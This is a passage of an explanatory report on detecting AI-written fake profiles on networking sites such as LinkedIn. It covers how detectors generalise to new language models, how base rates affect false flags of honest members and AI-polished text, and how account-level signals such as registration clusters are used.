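The vote probably failed on GPT-4 because only the GPT-3 and GPT-4 detectors recognised its text, and the other 11 outvoted them. Pooling the data avoided this problem. Leaving out the largest model of each family, including GPT-4, barely reduced performance as long as the smaller model from the same family stayed in.

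Trained without text from GPT-3 or GPT-4, the pooled detector did worse on GPT-4's news than the 50% a program would score by approving everything. Even if it missed every GPT-4 article, it must have flagged at least 14.6% of the human ones. Leaving out both LLaMA models lowered accuracy on LLaMA 13B's news only from 84.5% to 80.8%. A pool of models can therefore cover a new model if it includes a similar one, but a platform cannot know whether it does before the new model comes out.

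Newer results on unseen models are more encouraging. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on academic texts by people and by four model families (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama). The detector labelled each text as human, AI or a collaboration. It was 93.7% accurate on the families it was trained on and 92.7% on three new ones, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Accuracy fell to 72.7% on English-exam essays, a new kind of text, even though the AI essays came from families the detector was trained on.

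Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on nine of the ten kinds of text in a collection covering 27 models, then tested them on the tenth. The detectors gave 60% of the human texts at least a 95% probability of being AI-written. A platform could not have spotted these errors by looking for uncertain scores, because 99.4% of all scores were below 5% or above 95%.

Adjusting the detectors with ten labelled human texts and ten labelled AI texts of the new kind helped slightly. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the share of AI texts they caught rose from 59% to 62.5%. Combining the original and adjusted detectors raised it to 69%, compared with 80% in an ordinary test on familiar kinds of text. Using 50 examples instead of ten made almost no difference.

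Other researchers have changed the detector as well as the data. In *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025) took a weighted average of the scores of three detectors: a fine-tuned RoBERTa (with slightly more than half the weight), a method similar to DetectGPT, and a classifier that uses five features of style. Unlike Pu and colleagues' 13 detectors, these three rely on different evidence, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The system was trained on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and it was 94.2% accurate on a test that included two new models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now more than two years old.

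### Retraining after each release

If a detector misses text from a new model, its operator can generate text with that model and retrain, as the Houston team did with ChatGPT profiles. But the operator first has to notice the problem, which can take a long time, as it did with the commercial detector Pangram.

The company behind Pangram trains the detector on millions of texts and offers a browser extension that labels text on LinkedIn and other sites. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Emi (2025) reported in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that Pangram could detect the model's text without having trained on it. Emi also wrote that the company had not seen Pangram fail on any language model.

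OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, a week after Pangram announced the latest version of its detector in *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026). The next day, Masrour (2026) reported in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* that the detector had labelled 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 texts (99.5%) as fully AI-generated, again without having been trained on the model.

Ren and colleagues got a very different result at about the same time. They had GPT-5.4 and several older models rewrite the same 100 human-written scientific abstracts from 2010. Each model summarised an abstract, wrote a new one from the summary and checked the grammar. Pangram 3.2 flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully or partly AI-written. It caught nearly all the abstracts by older models and flagged none of the human ones.

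Ren and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that the length of the texts mattered, or that their prompt and abstracts were unlike Pangram's training data. Neither fully explains the difference, because Pangram did well on older models' versions of the same abstracts. Chance doesn't either, since the margin of error for 100 abstracts is only about nine percentage points. More likely, Pangram could handle a new model or an unfamiliar prompt, but not both together.

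The company's own test probably changed less, because Masrour used Pangram's in-house system for generating AI text, and the prompts may have resembled those used for the training data. Ten prompts from a smaller trial asked for pieces such as a college application essay, a story about an owl in New York and a company founder's farewell email. GPT-5.4 had to invent the content of these, whereas a scientist had supplied the content of each abstract.

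An impostor could ask a model to invent a career, which is closer to the company's prompts, or to rewrite a real member's profile, which is closer to the abstracts. Neither test included profiles, so it is uncertain which figure better predicts how Pangram 3.2 would have done on them.

On May 13, about ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to fix this. The company reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7, but did not give the miss rates. When Ren and colleagues repeated their test with a corrected version, 3.3.2, Pangram did much better on the GPT-5.4 abstracts.

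Retraining worked, but it came after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. The same disagreement has since come up with newer models. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a company figure of 99.64% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. But in the *SnapJudge* tests, the next version, Pangram 4, missed most of the passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These passages were also based on scientific papers, so Pangram may be particularly weak at detecting new models' writing about existing research.

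A platform that relied on Pangram could also wrongly flag genuine profiles. In *Pangram 3.3*, the documentation for that version, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) say the detector is meant for long texts in complete sentences and warn that lists and templated writing are more prone to false positives. The false positive rates they publish, between 0% and 0.49%, are for texts such as news, reviews, poems and recipes. None of the collections they list contains professional profiles, which consist largely of lists.

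A platform could instead retrain its own detector on profiles generated by each new model, but it has no access to models that impostors fine-tune privately.

### Learning from the texts that arrive

Test-time adaptation doesn't require access to the new model, because the detector learns from the unlabelled texts people submit. Ren and colleagues used a method that starts with texts known to be human and an unlabelled batch of human and AI writing. It looks for a rule that classifies all the known human texts as human, but as few texts in the batch as possible.

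The invented profiles from the previous section show how this works. Each is a pair of numbers, the stock phrases per 100 words and the variety of sentence length. The platform knows that people wrote (1, 7), (2, 6) and (3, 8). It then receives six new profiles: (2, 7), (3, 6), (6, 7), (7, 6), (8, 9) and (8, 2). It doesn't know that people wrote the first two, model B the next three and model A the last. Here is how four possible rules do:

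| Flag a profile if | Known human profiles flagged | New profiles passed |
|---|---|---|
| it has more than 5 stock phrases | 0 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| its stock phrases exceed its sentence variety | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| its sentence variety is below 5 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| it has more than 1 stock phrase | 2 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The method rejects the last rule because that rule flags known human profiles. Of the rest, it picks the rule about more than five stock phrases because that rule passes the fewest new profiles, only the two that people wrote. Training a detector on model A alone would have given no basis for choosing this rule.

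A short calculation shows why passing fewer texts leads to the right rule. Let λ be the share of the batch that people wrote and m the share of the AI texts that a rule misses. If the rule never flags human writing, the share of the batch that it passes is

λ + (1 − λ) × m

Every rule of this kind passes at least λ, and exactly λ only if m is 0, meaning that it catches every AI text. The platform doesn't need to know λ or which model wrote the texts, but it does need a large batch, and some rule must exist that separates human from AI writing. If people and models often wrote identical texts, the limit set by total variation distance would apply to this method too.

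Real detectors cannot try every rule, so Ren and colleagues train a small language model, DistilBERT, in repeated rounds:

1. The model learns to tell the known human texts from the batch, as if AI had written the whole batch.
2. The method estimates how much of the batch is human. Suppose 40% of the known human texts get a very high "human" score, but only 10% of the batch does. If no AI text scores that high, about a quarter of the batch is human, since 10/40 = 0.25.
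3. It sets aside the quarter of the batch that looks most human, treats the rest as AI and trains the model again.

Each round should give a better estimate of which texts to set aside. The researchers also tested a version that adds labelled AI text from an older model, as a platform with an existing detector could do.

### How well adaptation works

Ren and colleagues had five models rewrite abstracts from 2020: gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model that anyone can download), Llama 3.3, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Next and GPT-5.5. Their detectors classified one sentence at a time. The human sentences averaged about 23 words, as short as many profile fields.

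Supervised detectors almost always caught more than 89% of AI sentences when they had trained on text from the model that wrote them. A detector trained on Llama 3.3 text caught only 55% of the sentences written by gpt-oss-120b. Detectors adapted to a batch that included the new model's text had detection rates close to those of a supervised detector trained on that model, and sometimes higher. Adapted detectors also held up much better than fixed ones on AI text that had been deliberately rewritten to avoid detection.

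The method did about as well on four older models from the RAID benchmark. The supervised detectors in this table trained on one of the other three models. Their range depends on which model that was:

| New generator | AI texts missed, supervised | AI texts missed, adapted | Human texts flagged, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15–54% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama (chat version) | 3–53% | 1% | 5% |
| MPT (base version) | 3–59% | 3% | 3% |
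| MPT (chat version) | 10–58% | 1% | 13% |

The supervised detectors flagged 3–12% of the human texts, so adaptation greatly reduced misses with little or no increase in false alarms. However, the false alarm rate varied, with estimates for the chat version of MPT ranging from 3% to 47%. A platform that adapted its detector automatically could get a bad version without noticing.

Adapted detectors flagged many human texts as AI-written when the kind of text changed. In the five RAID tests where supervised detectors had flagged most of the human texts, such as the one that trained on book summaries and tested on abstracts, the adapted detectors still flagged 33–87% of the human texts. The known human texts and the human part of the batch in these tests came from the old kind of text, so the detectors had no human examples of the new kind to learn from.

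Adapting to one new model also doesn't prepare a detector for the next. A different adaptation method tested by Ren and colleagues worked on the model in the batch but did poorly on models that were in neither the batch nor the training data. The platform would have to keep adapting, though training one of these detectors takes only about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Zero-shot detectors are not a substitute for updating a trained detector, though they need no updates themselves. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC below 0.5 on abstracts written by GPT-5.5, which is worse than guessing.

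### What a batch of sign-ups would contain

Nobody appears to have tried test-time adaptation on profiles, and a batch of sign-ups would differ from the batches in these experiments. In the tests on new models, AI wrote half of the sentences in each batch. If 500 of 1,000 new profiles came from a new model, a rule that missed them all would pass 100% of the batch, while a perfect rule would pass 50%. If only three came from that model, the perfect rule would pass 99.7%, and a few mistakes on honest members could hide the 0.3-point difference between the two rules.

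In one test, Ren and colleagues varied the amount of AI text in a batch with 5,000 human sentences and found that relatively little was enough. But a rarely used model might contribute too few profiles to any batch, and the first impostors to use a popular new model would get through before enough of its text arrived. A platform could score recent sign-ups again after each update, but by then the accounts would have had time to make connections.

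The method also assumes that the known human texts represent all human writing. In the experiments on abstracts, the AI texts were rewrites of human ones, so both groups covered the same subjects. On a networking site, a batch might include many honest members from a country or profession that is rare among the known human profiles, and the detector could learn to flag them because they are unfamiliar.

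The method would probably flag AI-polished profiles too. If thousands of honest members use the same chatbot to write their About sections, those sections will resemble one another and differ from older human-written ones, which is the pattern the method looks for. Ren and colleagues did not test such mixed texts. They warn that people might be able to corrupt the detector by deliberately submitting misleading texts.

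### Human writing changes too

A detector also needs up-to-date examples of human writing, which are harder to get than AI text. To measure the effect of outdated examples, Ren and colleagues imagined that everyone had started using language models just after 2010, so that only older texts were reliably human. They trained supervised detectors on abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later human abstracts that predate ChatGPT.

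The detectors flagged 14.1% of the human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% from 2020. In the same experiment, a common method for estimating the AI-written share of a collection gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020. The true share was presumably close to zero in both years.

Test-time adaptation can also work the other way round to address this. The detector starts with known AI text, which a platform can generate at any time, and learns what current human writing looks like from the batch being tested. This version flagged 9.8% of the human sentences from 2010 and 10.2% of those from 2020, but it was worse at catching AI text than the supervised detectors.

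Each version therefore needs either the human writing or the AI writing to stay the same. Starting from human texts works when the models change, and starting from AI texts works when people's writing changes. On a networking site, both change at once, and Ren and colleagues did not test that combination.

Profiles may change faster than scientific abstracts, because new job titles, tools and skills appear every year. The genuine profiles in the LinkedIn datasets date from 2022 and early 2023, so few, if any, list prompt engineering as a skill. Newer language models can easily mention it in fake profiles, so a detector trained on these datasets might treat the term as a sign of AI.

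Large companies may be able to keep their detectors up to date for now. When Ren and colleagues estimated the share of AI-written text in recent abstracts, Pangram 3.3.2 gave a figure close to their adapted detector's. Their supervised detectors, trained on abstracts from 2020, estimated an increase more than three times as large. The true share is unknown, but the drift experiment suggests the lower estimate is closer.

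The only solution the researchers found, including in discussions with companies in the field, is to pay people to write new texts. They note that paid writing also differs from what people write for themselves. A networking site has an advantage because it can ask real members for profiles. But checking members' identities would not show that they wrote the profiles themselves, since a real person may still have used a chatbot.

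## How many fake and honest sign-ups would a text screen get wrong?

Suppose a million people sign up for a networking site, and 5% of them are impostors with AI-written profiles. A text detector scores every profile and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. That rate is close to what Gulati and colleagues measured after retraining, and the three miss rates below also come from their laboratory tests. Nobody has published error rates for real sign-ups, so the example is only an illustration.

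The million sign-ups consist of 50,000 fakes and 950,000 honest people. The detector flags 19,000 honest people whichever model wrote the fakes, but the number of fakes it misses depends on its training data:

| Detector's training data | False accept rate | Fakes missed | Fakes caught | Honest people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles from every model the impostors use | 1.34% | 670 | 49,330 | 19,000 | 72% |
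| Profiles from a sibling of the impostors' model | 18% | 9,000 | 41,000 | 19,000 | 68% |
| No AI-written profiles | 52% | 26,000 | 24,000 | 19,000 | 56% |

The last column shows the share of flagged sign-ups that are fake, which is 49,330 out of 68,330 in the first row. Worse detectors raise fewer flags, down to 43,000 in the last row, so an operator who tracked only the number of flags could wrongly conclude that fewer impostors were signing up.

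In practice, the detector would probably miss more fakes, because the published rates seem to include hand-made fakes, which are easier to catch. If it missed 30% of the profiles from the sibling model, 15,000 fakes would get through instead of 9,000. If a detector trained on no AI-written profiles missed two-thirds of them, about 33,000 would get through, and fewer than half of the profiles it flagged would be fake.

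### When fakes are rarer

If 1% of a million sign-ups are fake, the detector flags 19,800 of the 990,000 honest people. Even at the best false accept rate, it catches 9,866 of the 10,000 fakes, so only 33% of its flags are correct. That share falls to 29% for the sibling model and 20% for a detector trained on no AI-written profiles.

The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

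p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r)

where p is the base rate (the share of sign-ups that are fake), a is the false accept rate and r is the false reject rate. When fakes are rare, r matters far more than a. With 1% fakes, a detector that missed none at all would still be right in only 34% of its flags. Halving the false reject rate to 1% would raise that share to 50%. To be right nine times out of ten, the detector would need a false reject rate of about 0.11%.

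The existing tests are too small to show whether any profile detector is that good. Gulati and colleagues tested on 540 genuine profiles, and 0.11% of 540 is less than one profile. Even the 2% is uncertain. If a detector wrongly flags 11 of 540 profiles, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.6%. In the first example, that means wrongly flagging between 11,000 and 34,000 honest people.

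The real share of sign-ups that are fake is also unknown, because LinkedIn doesn't appear to publish it. Social Media Today, a marketing news site, reports that LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the EU in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. That could mean more fakes, better detection or both.

LinkedIn had about 1.15 billion members at the end of 2024, by a count that Gulati and colleagues cite, and more than 1.3 billion by August 2026, according to Rogelberg's *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (2026). That is a gain of about 45 million every six months. LinkedIn says it stopped almost 90 million fake accounts in the second half of 2025, so as a rough estimate, two-thirds of all attempts to join may have been fake.

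Most of those accounts were probably mass registrations by software, which a site can recognise without reading a profile. A text screen would be most useful on the accounts that get past such checks, and the share of fakes among those could be well below 1%, rather than two-thirds.

### Honest members who use AI

The example so far assumes that honest people write their own profiles. Both LinkedIn studies made nearly the same assumption and did not test AI-polished profiles.

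In 2023 LinkedIn introduced a tool, powered by GPT-4, that wrote headlines and About sections for paying subscribers, according to The Washington Post's *LinkedIn Has AI to Enhance Profiles. It Made Some Sound Robotic* (2023). TechTarget reported that the tool worked from what was already in the profile, such as the member's skills, education and experience. Gulati and colleagues trained their detectors to classify profiles written by GPT-4 Turbo as fake, so a similar detector might flag members who used LinkedIn's own tool.

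A detector that flags AI-polished profiles would flag something that LinkedIn permits. In its *Report March 2026* (2026) to the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, LinkedIn wrote that it was still launching AI features for members in late 2025. It has since become more cautious about posts, and in July 2026 it replaced a tool that rewrote them with one that only proofreads them, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said at the time that many people refine their thoughts with AI and that this isn't always bad.

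The best-known estimate of how much LinkedIn members use AI covers their posts, not their profiles. It comes from Pangram, a detector company that analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past on five sites. Its detector labelled just over 40% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, and about 30% of those between 50 and 250 words. LinkedIn accounted for a third of the posts scanned but 62% of those flagged, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

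Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when AI writing looks common. Its chief executive, Max Spero, estimates that the detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Even if the true rate were 50 times higher, false flags on purely human posts would explain only about half a percentage point of the 40%. A bigger concern is that members may have written some of the posts themselves and had a chatbot edit them. Spero considers the 40% a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to mute accounts that post AI text.

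Another detector company, Originality.ai, classified 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts as "likely AI". The posts came from only 99 influential profiles, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary members. Originality's detector also recognised only half of the authentic résumés in Loizidou and colleagues' test as authentic, which is a reason to doubt its estimate for other professional writing.

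Neither figure can be used to estimate the share of profiles written with AI. Frequent posters have a reason to produce text quickly, while most people rewrite their profile only now and then. But many people find it hard to describe themselves, and they may be more willing to ask a chatbot for help with a profile than with a post.

### What detectors do with polished text

*Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested 12 detectors on human writing polished by language models. The researchers started with 300 texts from six domains, including speeches and scientific abstracts, all written before language models were in wide use. Each of five models polished every text in 11 ways. Some instructions specified a degree of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", and others a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. The researchers discarded versions whose meaning had changed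 too much, leaving about 14,700.

Most of the detectors wrongly flagged 1–8% of the original texts. After GPT-4o minimally polished the texts, these detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of them, depending on the detector. In one published example, GPT-4o did little more than add commas, capitalise "Wednesday" and mark film titles.

The detectors also did not reliably flag heavily polished texts more often than lightly polished ones. One based on RoBERTa flagged 48% of the texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of the texts whether the model had been told to change 1% of the words or 75%. A platform could not use such scores to accept lightly polished profiles while rejecting rewritten ones.

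The results also depended on which model did the polishing. After extremely minor edits, the detectors flagged an average of 45% of the texts polished by Llama 2, but 25–32% of those polished by newer models. Two honest members could get different results for the same light edit because they used different chatbots. In the first example, the number of honest people flagged didn't depend on the language model, but that's true only if honest people don't use one.

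One remedy for unseen generators is to train the detector on more language models. This should help it catch more impostors, but it would probably also make it flag more of the honest members who use those models.

*ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) found an even larger effect in letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors judged 97–100% of the original letters to be human. After an AI model polished the letters for readability, the detectors flagged 75–85% as AI-generated, 15–25% of them with high confidence. A stricter threshold would therefore spare many polished texts but also let more fakes through.

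These detectors were all built to recognise AI writing, and a profile detector might be less sensitive to it. Since Ayoobi and colleagues' detector relied mainly on the Experience section, members who use AI only for their headline and About section might pass. Members who use it to rewrite their whole work history would be more likely to be flagged.

The table below adds AI-polished profiles to the example. It assumes the best detector, with a 1.34% false accept rate and a 2% false reject rate on unpolished profiles. The shares of honest people who polish their profiles are invented, and the two flagging rates are the lowest and highest that Saha and Feizi found for minimal polishing by GPT-4o.

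| Honest people who polish with AI | Polished profiles flagged | Honest people flagged (5% fakes) | Flags that are correct (5% fakes) | Flags that are correct (1% fakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19,000 | 72% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 26,600 | 65% | 26% |
| 10% | 75% | 88,350 | 36% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 41,800 | 54% | 18% |
| 30% | 75% | 227,050 | 18% | 4% |

In the worst case, the detector flags nearly a quarter of honest people. The share of flags that were correct was 72% for a fully trained detector and 56% for one that had seen no AI-written profiles. That share could fall to 18% if honest members polish their profiles with AI, even with a detector trained on every model that impostors use.

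Saha and Feizi recommend also training detectors on polished texts, and reporting how much AI was involved instead of a yes or no. Loizidou and colleagues trained a résumé classifier on authentic, AI-enhanced and AI-generated examples, which suggests that this can work for career documents. But even a correct "AI-enhanced" label would not show that the person is real.

### Profiles too short to judge

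The example also assumes that every profile contains enough text to score. Pangram excluded posts of fewer than 50 words from its LinkedIn analysis because its model can't classify them reliably. As an extreme case, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* points out that nobody can tell whether a single word came from a person or a machine.

A platform could score a nearly empty new profile, at the risk of many more errors, or wait until the member adds more text. Suppose it waits, and only 40% of new accounts, fake and honest alike, have enough text at sign-up. If 5% of new accounts are fake, the best detector scores 20,000 of the 50,000 fakes and misses 268 of those, and the other 30,000 get in unscored.

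In this case about 30,300 fakes get through, more than the 26,000 that got past the detector trained on no AI-written profiles. Waiting cuts the number of honest people flagged from 19,000 to 7,600, and 72% of the flags are still correct. But impostors can fill in their profiles later, so the platform would have to score profiles again whenever members add text, not just at registration.

### People who write in a second language

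A false reject rate of 2% is an average, and the detector may wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Suppose that a quarter of the 950,000 honest people write in a second language, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them but only 1% of the others. It would still wrongly flag 19,000 people in total, but 11,875 of them, or 63%, would be second-language writers.

Researchers disagree about how likely detectors are to wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. The concern comes largely from Liang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, in which detectors wrongly flagged most of these writers' essays. Jiangang Hao of ETS objects that the dataset was small and that people have used the result to argue for banning detectors altogether. In two 2024 studies using a large set of essays, Hao, Yang Jiang and colleagues found that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against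 non-native speakers.

The two results are compatible because the detectors were different. Liang and colleagues tested publicly available, general-purpose detectors. Hao's group built theirs for a particular writing test, where the questions are fixed and genuine answers are plentiful, so the detector could probably learn how second-language test-takers write. General detectors still seem to have the problem. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English and language environment.

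A networking site has millions of genuine profiles from many countries, so it could follow the ETS approach. A site that bought a general detector would be closer to the situation Liang and colleagues tested. Gulati and colleagues tested only English-language profiles and don't report error rates by members' first language, so their results don't show which outcome is more likely for profiles.

Second-language writers may also be flagged more often because they use AI more. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that, in the dermatology study, detectors were more likely to flag letters from 2024 than from 2020 when the writers came from three Asian countries where English is not the main language. Once the researchers had polished all the letters, the detectors flagged them at similar rates whatever the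 writers' background. So a detector could treat all polished text alike and still flag more second-language writers, because more of them use AI. Du and Koga caution that the study treated writers with a US affiliation as native speakers, although many researchers in the US grew up speaking another language.

### Blocking, asking for proof or ranking

A platform could use the detector's score to block an account, to ask its owner for more proof, or to decide which accounts a person should review first. The error rates are too high to justify blocking. If 5% of sign-ups were fake, even the best detector would turn away 19,000 honest people to stop 49,330 impostors. If 1% were fake, it would turn away two honest people for every impostor it stopped. That would rise to 24 honest people per impostor if 30% of honest people also polished their profiles and the detector flagged three-quarters of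 those.

Appeals would correct only some of these mistakes. Users in the EU have a legal right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions, and platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But many people may never appeal. In the second half of 2025, LinkedIn removed 3,254 posts and other items in Europe as misinformation. The people who posted them appealed 228 of the removals (7%) and won 110 of those appeals. If 7% of the 19,000 honest people appealed, the platform would hear from only about 1,300. People refused an account could well appeal at a different rate, but a low number of complaints would not show that a detector was accurate.

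The case for blocking would be much stronger if a profile detector wrongly flagged only one honest person in 10,000, as Pangram estimates for its own detector. It would then flag 95 honest people instead of 19,000. To show a rate that low with reasonable confidence, a platform would have to run the detector on about 30,000 genuine profiles and get no false flags. Those profiles would have to include recent ones by members who use AI, because they are the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

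Asking for more proof, such as confirmation of identity or employment, is easier to justify than closing an account because it takes an honest person only a few minutes. In the first example, the best detector would flag 68,330 people, or 7% of sign-ups, for this check. In the worst case with polished profiles, it would flag more than a quarter of sign-ups, and the platform might do better to ask everyone. Platforms also shouldn't rely on a text screen alone to decide whom to check, because it would miss most impostors who use a language model the detector wasn't trained on.

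Ranking accounts for human review tolerates errors best, since no one loses an account because of the score alone. LinkedIn is similarly mild with posts. Those its system flags as low-quality AI content are less likely to spread beyond the author's direct connections, according to CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026). LinkedIn says the system correctly identified generic content 94% of the time in early tests, but The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* points out that the company has not published how often it flags legitimate posts.

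Reviewers would need more than the profile text. If they did no better on the 68,330 accounts flagged per million sign-ups than the participants in Gulati and colleagues' experiment, they would let through about 19,100 fakes that the detector had caught and still reject about 8,900 honest people. At five minutes per account, the review would take about 5,700 hours.

A ranked list would also put fake profiles from models in the detector's training data near the top and those from a new model near the bottom, where nobody looks. Retraining the detector on the fakes that reviewers confirmed would then mostly add examples from models it was already trained on.

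A platform can guard against this by having reviewers investigate a random sample of the accounts that the detector passed. If 5% of all sign-ups were fake, 1,000 passed accounts would contain about one fake if the detector had been trained on text from every model in use, about 10 if impostors had switched to a sibling model, and about 27 if the detector missed 52% of the fakes. A jump from one to 10 would be a clear warning, as long as the reviewers have enough evidence to recognise the fakes.

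## What can a platform check besides the wording of a profile?

A fake account leaves traces that have nothing to do with the model that wrote its profile. Someone registers it over a particular internet connection at a particular time, and then uses it to contact people. An impostor who switches from ChatGPT to Claude changes none of this. Much of the evidence appears only after sign-up, however:

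| Evidence | When a platform can first use it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared connections, sign-up times and naming patterns | At sign-up, once several related accounts exist | A lone account |
| Profile photo | When the member uploads one | New image generators, stolen photos |
| Connection requests | After the first few requests | Fakes that real people accept |
| Posts and other activity | After days or weeks | Accounts that do little |
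| Reports from members | After the fake has contacted someone | Fakes that nobody notices |
| Identity documents | When the member agrees to a check | Forged papers, rented or hijacked accounts |
| Confirmation by a colleague | After a year's acquaintance on the site | Accomplices |

### Accounts that sign up together

Large schemes need many accounts, and their operators tend to create them in batches. Each account may look genuine by itself while the batch looks odd. Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) built a system for LinkedIn on this idea, which they describe in *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*. It works in three steps:

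1. It groups accounts that registered on the same date from the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.
2. It describes each group with statistics on what its members typed, such as their names, email addresses, employers and universities. Some statistics compare the accounts with one another, for instance by checking whether all the email addresses follow the same pattern of letters and digits. Others compare them with LinkedIn's whole membership, for instance by checking whether all the names are rare.
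3. A classifier gives the group a single score, and LinkedIn can act on all its accounts at once.

Suppose five people register from one office with the email names maria.lopez, jchen84, dev_patel, sofia and tom.b.reid, which follow five different patterns. Five accounts from another location use annak4471, peters2093, lauram7716, davidb5508 and marias3127, which all consist of letters followed by four digits. None of the names in the second group is suspicious by itself, but real colleagues would rarely all choose that form.

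The system reached an AUROC of 0.98 on groups held back from training and 0.95 on a separate sample. LinkedIn deployed the system, which had found more than 250,000 fake accounts by the time the paper appeared.

Language models have probably weakened the second step. An operator can now ask a model for 50 varied names with matching email addresses and employers, as the North Korean group Jasper Sleet did with names. The first step doesn't depend on text, but an operator can defeat it by paying for access to many home internet connections. Honest people also share internet addresses, so if a university class signs up during a careers workshop, one wrong score could affect every student.

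WeChat, China's largest social network, uses a system called Ianus that compares new accounts in pairs, so it doesn't rely on a single shared address. Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations*. They found in labelled registrations that fake accounts tend to register in step with one another and in unusual ways. Ianus scores every pair of new accounts for both patterns and links the pairs with high scores. Fake accounts end up densely linked, while honest users have few links or none.

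In a simplified version, a pair of accounts gets one point for each of three things they share: an IP address, a type of phone and a naming pattern. Pairs with at least two points are linked. Accounts A, B and C share all three, so each is linked to the other two. Account D registered over the same café Wi-Fi but shares nothing else with them, so it gets only one point with each and isn't linked. A rule that treated all accounts at that address as one group could have blocked D as well.

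Ianus flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and manual checks by WeChat's security team found that more than 96% of the flags were correct. Ianus therefore flagged up to 16,000 honest people per million sign-ups. If it missed no fakes, its false reject rate could have been as high as 2.6%, which is not clearly better than the 2% that Gulati and colleagues measured for their retrained profile detectors. Its flags were much more reliable than those in the previous section's sign-up examples, mainly because so many of WeChat's new accounts were fake.

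### What accounts do after sign-up

Fake accounts that get past registration must contact people to be useful. Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) describes an algorithm for catching fakes early, when they have few connections and may not yet have harmed anyone. SybilEdge classifies new users by whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. It gives more weight to people whom fakes prefer to approach, and to people who respond differently to fakes and real users.

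For example, suppose a woman accepts 80% of requests from real people but only 40% of requests from fakes. She ignores fakes three times as often as real people (60% versus 20%), so when she ignores a request, the odds that it came from a fake triple. If three such people ignore a new account, the odds that it is fake rise 27-fold. An account with a 1% chance of being fake would then have about a 21% chance.

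In Facebook's tests, SybilEdge had an AUROC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few friend requests. It doesn't read profile text, but its accuracy depends on how people respond to the profiles they read. If a language model makes a fake profile more convincing, more people will accept its requests, and the gap in acceptance rates between real and fake accounts that SybilEdge measures will shrink. Gulati and colleagues' participants took more than a third of fakes for genuine, so some of that gap may already be gone.

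Other systems look for accounts that act together. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) built SynchroTrap, which groups accounts that perform similar actions at around the same time for a sustained period. It found more than two million malicious accounts in a month at Facebook and Instagram. Like the registration methods, SynchroTrap depends on operators running many accounts at once.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine behaviour with AI-text detection in a more recent system, *TRACE-Bot*. They tested it on 2,280 Twitter accounts, half of them bots that used language models, and on 2,906 accounts belonging to people or simulated bots. The system uses three kinds of evidence. The first is profile data, including the bio, follower count and account creation date. The second is activity. The system records an account's original posts, reposts and replies as a string of letters, then compresses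 it. A repetitive string shrinks more, which suggests automation. The third is a set of scores from two AI-text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, for everything the account posted.

Wang and colleagues then removed one or two kinds of evidence at a time. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Evidence used | Twitter accounts | Simulated bots |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data and activity | 98.0% | 98.5% |
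| Profile data alone | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores alone | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Activity alone | 88.2% | 55.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the system needs all three kinds of evidence, but profile data alone did at least as well as the three combined. Adding the AI-text scores to the other two kinds improved the result by about two accounts in a Twitter test of 456, and made it slightly worse on the simulated bots.

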